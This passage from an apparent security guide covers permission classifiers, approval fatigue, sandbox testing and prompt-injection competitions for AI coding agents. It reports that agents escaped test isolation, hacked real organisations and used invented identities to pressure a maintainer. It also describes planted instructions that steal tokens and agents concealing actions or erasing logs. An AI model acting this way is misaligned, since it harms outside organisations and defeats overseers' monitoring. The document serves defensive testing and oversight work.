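| A person approves every action | Constant interruptions and fading attention | Works if the prompt reveals the harm | Works if the person knows the target | Works if the person notices |
| Fixed rules decide | Somebody has to write and update them | Stops any action on the list | Misses a permitted command aimed at the wrong target | Can't tell whether the user asked for a permitted action |
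| A permission classifier decides | Extra computation, some wrong blocks and some misses | Catches many harmful actions | Often lacks the facts about the target | Compares the action with the request, with errors |
| Nothing is checked inside a sandbox | Setup, and tasks that fail for lack of access | Confines the damage | Confines the damage | Confines the damage |

Whether a person approves an action depends on what they see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear, with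 some reports having both problems.

Fixed rules need no attention during a session and produce the same result every time, but like lists of permitted commands, they match only an action's form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules developers had written in CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and human annotators' labels suggested the share was much lower. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because patterns don't inspect what a commit contains.

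A sandbox with no further checks also leaves people free to work, but it doesn't protect the files inside it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent in isolated containers on 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote a project file. Without approval, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. The sandbox protected the rest of the machine, which is enough only if the team can replace the files the agent was working on.

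### How a permission classifier decides

A permission classifier is a model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has the most published measurements. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

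The harness first applies fixed rules, which settle many actions without the classifier. For the others, it gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also withholds tool outputs, because planted instructions usually arrive there. The classifier starts with a quick check that errs towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier reasons about the same material before deciding. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. A person steps in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

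Anthropic measured an early version on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Real actions beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Missed 17% |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. The reasoning step also involves a trade-off, because the quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the unauthorised actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

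In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

Two outside companies tested the classifier against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks off, so this test is weak evidence of how much protection the classifier added.

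In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package whose ordinary-looking test instructions install another one.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic supports the new default mainly with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

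The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Showing them fewer prompts would probably still have helped.

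Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and delivery pressure. A tool that treats them as a preference could give standing permission for actions that users approved only because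 they were tired or rushed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

Both percentages are shares of sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, and only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data, so they aren't rates for ordinary sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions they are based on. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. If the pipeline flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

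### What the study supports

The study supports a new default in a product Anthropic sells, so Anthropic's choice of commands and testers deserves scrutiny. The testers didn't own the code and lost nothing if a command damaged it. Developers protecting a real database have more reason to read the prompt and know better what the command would destroy, so they might well catch more than 13.6%.

Using clearly dangerous commands strengthens the finding about human review, because people who approve an obvious danger will probably approve a subtle one too. But obvious dangers are easier for the classifier, which has more trouble when the danger depends on what the user authorised.

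Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the 89% depends heavily on them. It also doesn't report how many of the routine commands in these sessions the classifier would have blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

Human reviewers did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automated review by a model, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

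The group with rules stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions. Automated review stopped 14.5 percentage points more, and people who approved each action stopped 20.1 points more. The rules did badly largely because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. They then had to decide when each action came up, and they often approved it. A person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

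Unlike Anthropic's testers, Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, which described everyday actions without recommending approval, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Such frequent problems may have kept them more alert than one dangerous command in a long session would. The two studies differ too much to show which condition mattered most, but together they suggest that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

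Anthropic's study still supports the narrower conclusion that a classifier catches obvious dangers better than people clicking through a long series of raw commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier account of auto mode, it called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

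### The stress test of spring 2026

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently and found a much higher miss rate. They wrote 128 scenarios around four routine jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how directly they stated the action, how many items they covered and whether the items were in production. The scenarios mixed items the agent was allowed to change with very similar ones it had to leave alone.

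The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the authorised scope. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions (about 20%).

The ambiguity of the tasks probably explains part of the gap between this result and Anthropic's. In the tester study, the command looked dangerous. In the stress test, a command could be correct for one item and wrong for its neighbour, depending on details such as who owned it, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool outputs that might show the owner. But vague wording alone doesn't explain the misses, because the miss rate was still about 81% when the user stated the action explicitly, and it showed no clear trend as the wording became vaguer.

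The mix of actions also affects the miss rate. By design, auto mode exempts some kinds of action from the classifier, including 93 of the 253 actions here. Among the 160 it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. One of the four jobs, removing stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that job, the overall miss rate would have been about 64%.

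Anthropic's earlier figure of 17% also has a selection problem. It is based on 52 unauthorised actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest for a classifier to recognise.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because the two figures describe different workloads. They tested one agent model on synthetic tasks, with one run per scenario. Since April, Anthropic has changed the classifier so that it receives the state of a Git repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and checks whether a push goes to a public or private destination. A team whose agents clean up shared systems should still expect a miss rate well above 11%, because its requests resemble those in the stress test.

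Clearer requests can prevent some of these errors before any check takes place. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 differently worded instructions, with approval switched off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it crossed a boundary by changing the wrong object or doing more than necessary. Unclear targets were the main reason agents changed the wrong object, and agents were barely more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would be serious. If a developer names the exact branch to delete, both the agent and the approver can check the deletion against that name.

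### One hundred dangerous commands

Applied to 100 dangerous commands, the published rates give these results:

| Check | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| A person, average of the tester study | 14 | 86 |
| A person, early in a session | 17 | 83 |
| A person, after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 95 |
| The classifier, on the tester study's commands | 89 | 11 |
| Auto mode, on the stress test's unsafe actions | 19 | 81 |
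| A sandbox with no other check | 0 | 100, with the damage confined |

Neither study measured fixed rules. A fixed rule stops every command it covers and no others, so the result depends on which commands the rules cover.

Multiplying a person's miss rate by a classifier's gives their combined miss rate only if the two checks fail independently, and in the tester study they did not. The product of the study's two miss rates, 0.864 × 0.110 = 0.095, is therefore not a valid estimate of how often both checks would miss.

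Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people stopped six that the classifier allowed. Since people stopped 143 in total, both checks must have caught 137, and 110 commands, or 10.4% of the total, got past both. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, where the team would need their help most.

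The difference between 9.5 and 10.4 is small because the result in this study depended mostly on the classifier. The error could be much larger for ambiguous requests, where a person and a classifier may both lack the same facts about the target. A team also can't multiply the testers' 86% by the stress test's 81%, because those rates come from different sets of commands.

The result also depends on how the team connects the two checks. If either can block a command, together they stop about 90 of the 100. If the person sees only the commands the classifier has blocked, the person can't catch any of its 11 misses. If the person can also overrule each block, the team stops only the commands that both would refuse, which is 13 in 100 on these figures. People would presumably take more care after a warning, but the study didn't test that. It is safer if users can't overrule the most serious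 blocks with a click. Auto mode does this when a command would send secrets or code to outsiders, so the user has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

### Judging an action by its effects

People and classifiers that see only the text of a command may not be able to tell what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, which in one project removes only files that a build can regenerate but in another deletes the source code and its history.

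A tool called Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before approval. Caper records which files changed, what the command tried to send over the network and whether it read credentials. A model compares this short report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

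The researchers compared Caper with other checks on 682 general tasks, and on the 102 tasks in which a tool hid the harm. Each hidden-harm task also had a safe twin, with an identical request and command but a harmless tool:

| Check | Harm in the general tasks | Harm in the hidden-harm tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
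| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The comparison ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Caper's developers also ran the comparison themselves and tried each task only once. A further test on the hidden-harm tasks removed the report to measure its value. Without the report, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. A stricter approver with the same information would presumably block more safe work.

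A trial run can miss harmful behavior because a program may detect the test environment or act later. It also can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so Caper disables the network. The researchers tested only a model as the approver, but a person faces the same difficulty in judging the raw command.

### Where to spend human attention

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens when reviewers tire. In one version, the reviewer is reliable for 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable. When this reviewer checked all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of the actions were sent for review. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by surrounding one harmful request with many routine ones. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the percentages are only illustrative. The model does show how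 an extra approval request can reduce safety by using up attention that the reviewer needs for a later one.

Some companies already mix the arrangements this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers, who are presumably satisfied with the product. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use auto mode for most work but forbid the most dangerous commands outright. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, stops auto mode from approving messages to other people.

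A sensible rule is to ask a person only when an action is hard to reverse or affects people outside the team, and to make each prompt show what will actually happen. The online shop's team could divide its agents' actions like this:

| Action | What decides |
|---|---|
| Edit ordinary source files or run tests | The sandbox, with no prompt |
| Delete backups or read production credentials | A fixed rule and missing permissions, with no prompt |
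| Fetch an unfamiliar web page or push to the agent's own branch | The classifier |
| Send a message to a customer, publish text or issue a refund | A person |
| Delete live data or change the production database's structure | A person, with a separate job applying the approved change |

The classifier's misses in the third row are tolerable only if the sandbox keeps valuable data away from the agent. If it doesn't, the team should narrow the agent's access rather than add prompts, which would bring back the fatigue. The team also has to list few actions in the last two rows. If customer messages alone produce fifty prompts a day, the fixed set of approved replies would protect customers better than a tired reviewer.

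A useful approval prompt for deleting live data would give the number of records, the database they are in, the age of the newest backup and the user's original request. "Delete 3,412 orders from the live shop; newest backup 40 minutes old; you asked to remove test orders" gives the reader a reason to stop, which a raw database command does not. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action is recoverable. The harness should get these facts from the system itself, because a description written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. GhostApproval showed that even a file name in a prompt can be misleading. If the harness can't determine the effect, it should state that in the prompt and hold the action until somebody has tried it on a copy.

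## Testing the restrictions before relying on them

Restrictions can fail in ways that their settings don't show, like the Cline token that still worked although the management page didn't list it. A team should therefore try out each restriction directly before an agent depends on it:

1. Write down an outcome that must not happen, in terms someone can check, such as "an order disappears from the production database".
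2. Build a disposable copy of the system with the agent's real permissions and fake secrets.
3. Run ordinary tasks and hostile ones.
4. Judge each run by the state of the system and not by the agent's account of it.
5. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the harness or a permission changes.

### Testing the shop's deployment agent

To test the deployment agent that it limited to staging, the online shop's team could create a second hosting account with the same roles, proxy and network rules, and fill both its staging and "production" databases with invented orders. The permissions have to match exactly, because if the copy gives the agent a narrower token than the real system does, the test will miss real failures.

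Each fake secret is a unique string that unlocks nothing outside the copy. If the string turns up in a log or an outgoing request, the team knows which secret leaked and in which run. An agent could encode the string before sending it, and a search for the original would miss it, so the team also records all outgoing traffic and treats any request to an unexpected destination as a failure.

The tasks cover ordinary work and the three causes of harm:

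| Task | What it imitates | What the team checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy to staging and summarise the error log | Ordinary work | The new version runs in staging and nothing else has changed |
| The same request, with an instruction planted in the log | An attacker | Production orders and outgoing traffic |
| "Clear out the old test orders", when some production orders have similar names | An honest mistake | Every production order is still there |
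| Deploy with a staging credential that fails, while another token lies in a nearby file | An agent exceeding its scope, as at PocketOS | Whether the hosting log shows any use of the other token |

The ordinary task is necessary because a restriction that blocks everything would pass all the hostile tests. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested both attacks and ordinary work. They ran the agent OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of their 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. They then added a filter on the agent's inputs and a check before each tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, this defence either blocked or held for human review every attack that would have reached its goal. It interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. They designed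 the defence around these attacks and warn against treating the result as a general claim of safety.

A hijacked agent may conceal what it did, and an honest one may be wrong, as Replit's agent was about restoring the database. Zhao and colleagues therefore inspected sent emails, transaction records and security settings instead of relying on the agent's account. Isbarov and colleagues checked the repository through GitHub's programming interface, because an instruction that fools the agent can't alter the result of that check. Some outcomes, such as a review that overlooks a flaw, leave no trace of this kind, so somebody has to read the review.

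A clean result may also mean that the attack never reached the agent, as happened when GitHub didn't start a job for a pull request from a fork. The team should check the harness's log to confirm that the agent read the planted text. Even if it did, the model may have ignored the instruction, in which case the run didn't test the restriction.

The team can test a restriction without the model by running a script inside the agent's sandbox that sends the forbidden request with the agent's own credentials. If the hosting service refuses the request, the restriction holds however badly the model behaves. The script has to try every route the agent has, including its built-in tools and MCP servers. One or two attempts per route are usually enough, because a fixed rule gives the same result each time.

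Updates can make the test results better or worse. A new model may resist more attacks, while a new version of the harness may load instructions from a file that the team hasn't protected. The team should record the exact versions it tested and hold back each update until the tests pass. Holding back updates also delays security fixes, so it helps to have a set of direct tests that runs in minutes.

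### Simulators missed most of the real attacks

Live copies take work to build. Many research benchmarks instead simulate the agent's tools with a program that intercepts each tool call and returns an invented result. Isbarov and colleagues compared three of these benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live runs in GitInject.

The researchers wrote ten attack tasks for build pipelines. Six depended on things that exist only on a real runner, such as a saved token. Two used actions that a real runner blocks, and two were controls that a simulator can represent fully. They combined these tasks with five models and two ordinary jobs, then kept the 69 combinations, which they call attack channels, that all three simulators and the live system could run. In live runs, 14 channels succeeded and 55 failed.

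| Method | Real successes found | Real successes missed | False alarms | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 (71.4%) | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| Predicting that every attack fails | 0 | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

The misses occurred because the simulated command line had nothing to steal. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to read the token that the checkout step saves. The agent would find the token on a real runner, but the same command returns nothing in the simulator, where no checkout step has run. The simulator then records a failed attack even though the model followed the instruction. AgentDojo's false alarms occurred because the simulator lacked a real runner's protections, which hide some secrets from the agent's commands and block some connections.

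The agreement figures are misleading because most of the attacks fail. Predicting failure every time would match the live results for 55 of the 69 channels, or 79.7%, and this is what InjecAgent and ToolEmu did. AgentDojo was the only simulator to detect any of the attacks that succeeded live, but it scored lower because of its eight false alarms. A team comparing test tools should therefore check what share of the successful attacks each one misses.

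These miss rates apply only to this set of tasks, most of which the researchers built around features that the simulators lack. The 69 channels come from just ten tasks, so they aren't all independent, and the paper's 95% interval for AgentDojo's miss rate, 45% to 88%, is probably too narrow. Isbarov and colleagues stress that none of the three benchmarks was designed for build pipelines, and that a simulator with a realistic runner would do better.

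Simulation is still useful for preparing attacks quickly. For some workflows, GitInject can rebuild the agent's prompt locally and try a new wording in under five seconds, while a live run typically takes one to two minutes. A live run then tests any wording that looks promising.

### The public competition on prompt injection

A team that tests its own restrictions can try only the attacks it thinks of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people tried such attacks on 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with AI companies and government institutes from the UK and the US. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

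The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. The entrant knew exactly which harmful action to trigger and controlled one passage in something the agent read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take that action and then give the user a reply that didn't reveal it. In most scenarios, software checked for the action and a language model scored the reply.

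No model resisted every attack. The attack success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, entrants succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. The success rate was 2.5% for attacks on coding agents, 3.1% for computer use and 4.8% for tool use. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that successes continued at a roughly constant rate as entrants put in more effort.

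The rates depend on what the researchers counted. They divided successes by all attempts, including those entrants never submitted for judging, which gives 3.2% across all models. Of the submitted attacks, 12.8% succeeded. The concealment requirement also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. A team worried about losing data should count every deletion, whether or not the agent reports it.

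Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one chance, since a real attacker would rarely see the agent's whole conversation. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off additional filters, and most models ran without their reasoning mode. But real attackers can spread an attack over several steps, which the competition did not allow.

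The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. A test set collected from weak models can therefore make a stronger model look safe. Some attacks failed when replayed against the model they had originally worked on, so a single run per attack is unreliable.

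Newer models do better, though their tests differ too much to rank them against these results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier competition, found that ten tries brought attackers' success rate close to 100% for most models. In a more recent Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, planted instructions succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

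### How many clean runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance that *n* runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, a team needs so many clean runs that a true rate of 1% would produce such a streak no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The team therefore needs 299 clean runs. The same calculation gives the number for other limits:

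| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, if the rate equals the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | Over 99.9% |
| Below 5% | 59 | 99% |
| Below 1% | 299 | 63% |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

The last column shows why a 1% success rate is not low when an attacker can make 100 attempts at almost no cost.

Isbarov and colleagues give a 43% upper limit for the success rate of an attack that failed in all five runs. This limit comes from the Wilson interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion. When no attack succeeds, the interval's upper end is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With five runs, this is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. Because the Wilson interval allows for error in both directions, a team would need 381 runs with no successful attack to bring the upper end below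 1%. The two methods differ somewhat, but both require hundreds of runs.

If one attack succeeds, the team can't drop that run from the count. It would need 473 runs in total, with no other successes, to support the same claim of a rate below 1%. If the team changes the system to stop the attack, it has to start counting again.

All these numbers assume that runs are independent, but real attempts often aren't. In a Gray Swan benchmark described by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten tries and 99% of the time in 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The model probably resists attacks in some scenarios almost every time and often fails in others, so repeating an attack adds less than the formula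 predicts.

Repeating one planted instruction 299 times tests only that instruction. Spreading the runs over different wordings, places and goals is better, but it still covers only attacks similar to those in the set. An attacker who learns from each failure may find a different one. Dziemian and colleagues note that tailored attacks have beaten defences that were originally reported to stop every attack. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%.

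Doing 299 live runs one after another takes five to ten hours, at one to two minutes each. A team should reserve live runs for behaviour that only the model controls, such as what the agent writes in a public comment. Where a permission can prevent the outcome, sending the forbidden request directly is a quicker and more convincing test.

### Tests that reached real organisations

A hostile test encourages an agent to do something harmful, so a gap in the test's isolation can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, several organisations found that this had happened to them.

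OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face after breaking out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's report on its own tests. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Four of the six affected the same organisation, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. The models' instructions described the exercises as a simulation without internet access, according to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026). But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

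The third case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In its test, agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

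In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. It also cautions that the events were few and happened under unusual conditions, and that it isn't clear when the agents understood that their targets were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar cases on the same day.

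A company testing a deployment agent would normally leave the vendor's filters on and wouldn't ask the agent to break into anything. Its tests still involve planted instructions and tempting credentials, and the three cases suggest several requirements:

- **Check the boundary from inside before the agent starts.** A script should try to reach outside addresses by every route, including DNS. Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it.
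- **Use two barriers that don't share a weakness.** OpenAI's agents needed one unknown flaw to get out. A second block on the surrounding network, outside the test machine, could contain an agent that escapes the first.
- **Approve each outside destination individually.** The team can download tools beforehand or serve them from a local copy. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access.
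- **Watch the runs as they happen.** AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Monitoring built for the test could have blocked the first action.
- **Keep runs apart.** One of AISI's agents left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Besides spreading the harm, this makes the runs dependent on each other and undermines any calculation of success rates.
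- **Make sure the task has a permitted solution, and state its limits.** Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the agent had to go beyond the intended scope. Correct instructions aren't enough, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed.
- **Name one person who confirms the isolation.** This matters most when an outside company runs the test.

These rules are hard to follow in live tests on a public platform, because the agent needs access to the platform. Isbarov and colleagues attacked only repositories they had created and used their own accounts and keys. That protects other people's projects as long as the agent stays within the test. AISI's agents used GitHub for their most serious actions, so a rule that allows the whole site is too broad. A proxy should forward only requests that concern the test repository, and the token used for them should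 work only there.

The shop's team can avoid the public platform for most of its tests by running a private code server inside the isolated network. Planted instructions that tell the agent to send data out should use an address under `.test`, an ending reserved for testing that no one can register. When the tests finish, the team deletes the copy and revokes its credentials.

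## Monitoring agents, withdrawing access and recovering

Once the online shop's deployment agent passes its tests, it starts work on the real system, where it will encounter situations the tests didn't cover. The team then relies on logs to notice harm and on a prepared plan to undo it.

### What to log

A useful log lets an investigator trace a change back to the request and the text that led to it. For the deployment agent, one record might contain:

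| Field | Example | What it helps the team establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and session | The deployment agent, session 4821, with its model and harness versions | Which session to stop, and whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Person | The developer who started the session, or the owner of a scheduled run | Whose request the agent was carrying out |
| Tool call and arguments | "Deploy version 212 to staging" | Exactly what the agent asked for |
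| Untrusted material read beforehand | An error log containing a customer's text | Whether a planted instruction could be the cause |
| Resulting change | Version 211 replaced by version 212 | Whether the request took effect, and what to restore |
| Network destination | The hosting service's address and the amount of data sent | Whether data left, and where it went |

The log should include untrusted material as the agent received it, including any hidden comments, because a stranger can edit or delete an issue after an attack. This material is easy to leave out because reading it changes nothing. A log that includes it will contain customers' data and sometimes passwords, so the program that writes the log should mask known secrets, and only a few people should have access.

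In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan recommend logging calls to MCP servers and changes to a project's dependencies. They warn that ordinary monitoring tools may have trouble detecting a small leak in a long exchange between an agent and its tools.

A shared login can keep a team from finding out who made a harmful change. Suppose 40 orders disappear, and the database log names only an account that two developers and three agents use. The team can't tell whether a person or an agent deleted the orders. If it was an agent, the team can't identify the session, so it doesn't know what the agent had read or what else it changed. The team also can't block that agent without locking out everyone else on the account. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar recommends short-lived tokens that identify the user behind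 each request instead of a fixed key for the whole service.

An agent that can write to its own log can erase evidence, as in the six cyber agencies' scenario where an insider asked a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs. The harness and the credential proxy should immediately send each record to a separate account that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions. The agent must have no credential for that account.

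The team should also compare logs from different systems. If a request appears in the hosting service's log but not in the proxy's, something has bypassed the proxy. If records stop arriving from a session that is still running, the team should find out why.

### Signals for each permission

Each permission has its own warning signs, and most of them can have an innocent cause:

| Permission | Signal | Possible innocent cause |
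|---|---|---|
| Edit files | A change to an instruction file, skill, memory file or harness setting | A developer asked the agent to record how to run the tests |
| Run commands | Reading a credential file or listing all environment variables | A build tool is loading its settings |
| Use the network | A new destination or an unusually large upload | The task needs a new package |
| Change a repository | An edit to a pipeline file or a new dependency | A routine upgrade |
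| Publish | A new public repository, or a post from an unexpected account | A developer's own open-source work |
| Change live data | A burst of deletions, or the use of a token that nobody gave the agent | Clearing out expired records |

Monitoring should do more than count deletions. It should raise an alarm at any attempt to delete a whole database or storage volume, because PocketOS's agent destroyed a database and its backups with one request. Even with that alarm, nobody could have responded within the nine seconds the deletion took. McKerchar makes the same point about network traffic, where monitoring alone detects a leak too late and restrictions alone miss unexpected routes.

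Many companies already run endpoint detection software, which monitors computers for behaviour typical of an intruder. McKerchar, whose company sells such software, advises installing it on every machine that runs an agent, including build machines. He acknowledges that the software can't determine intent. If an agent with legitimate instructions deletes the wrong folder, the command looks normal.

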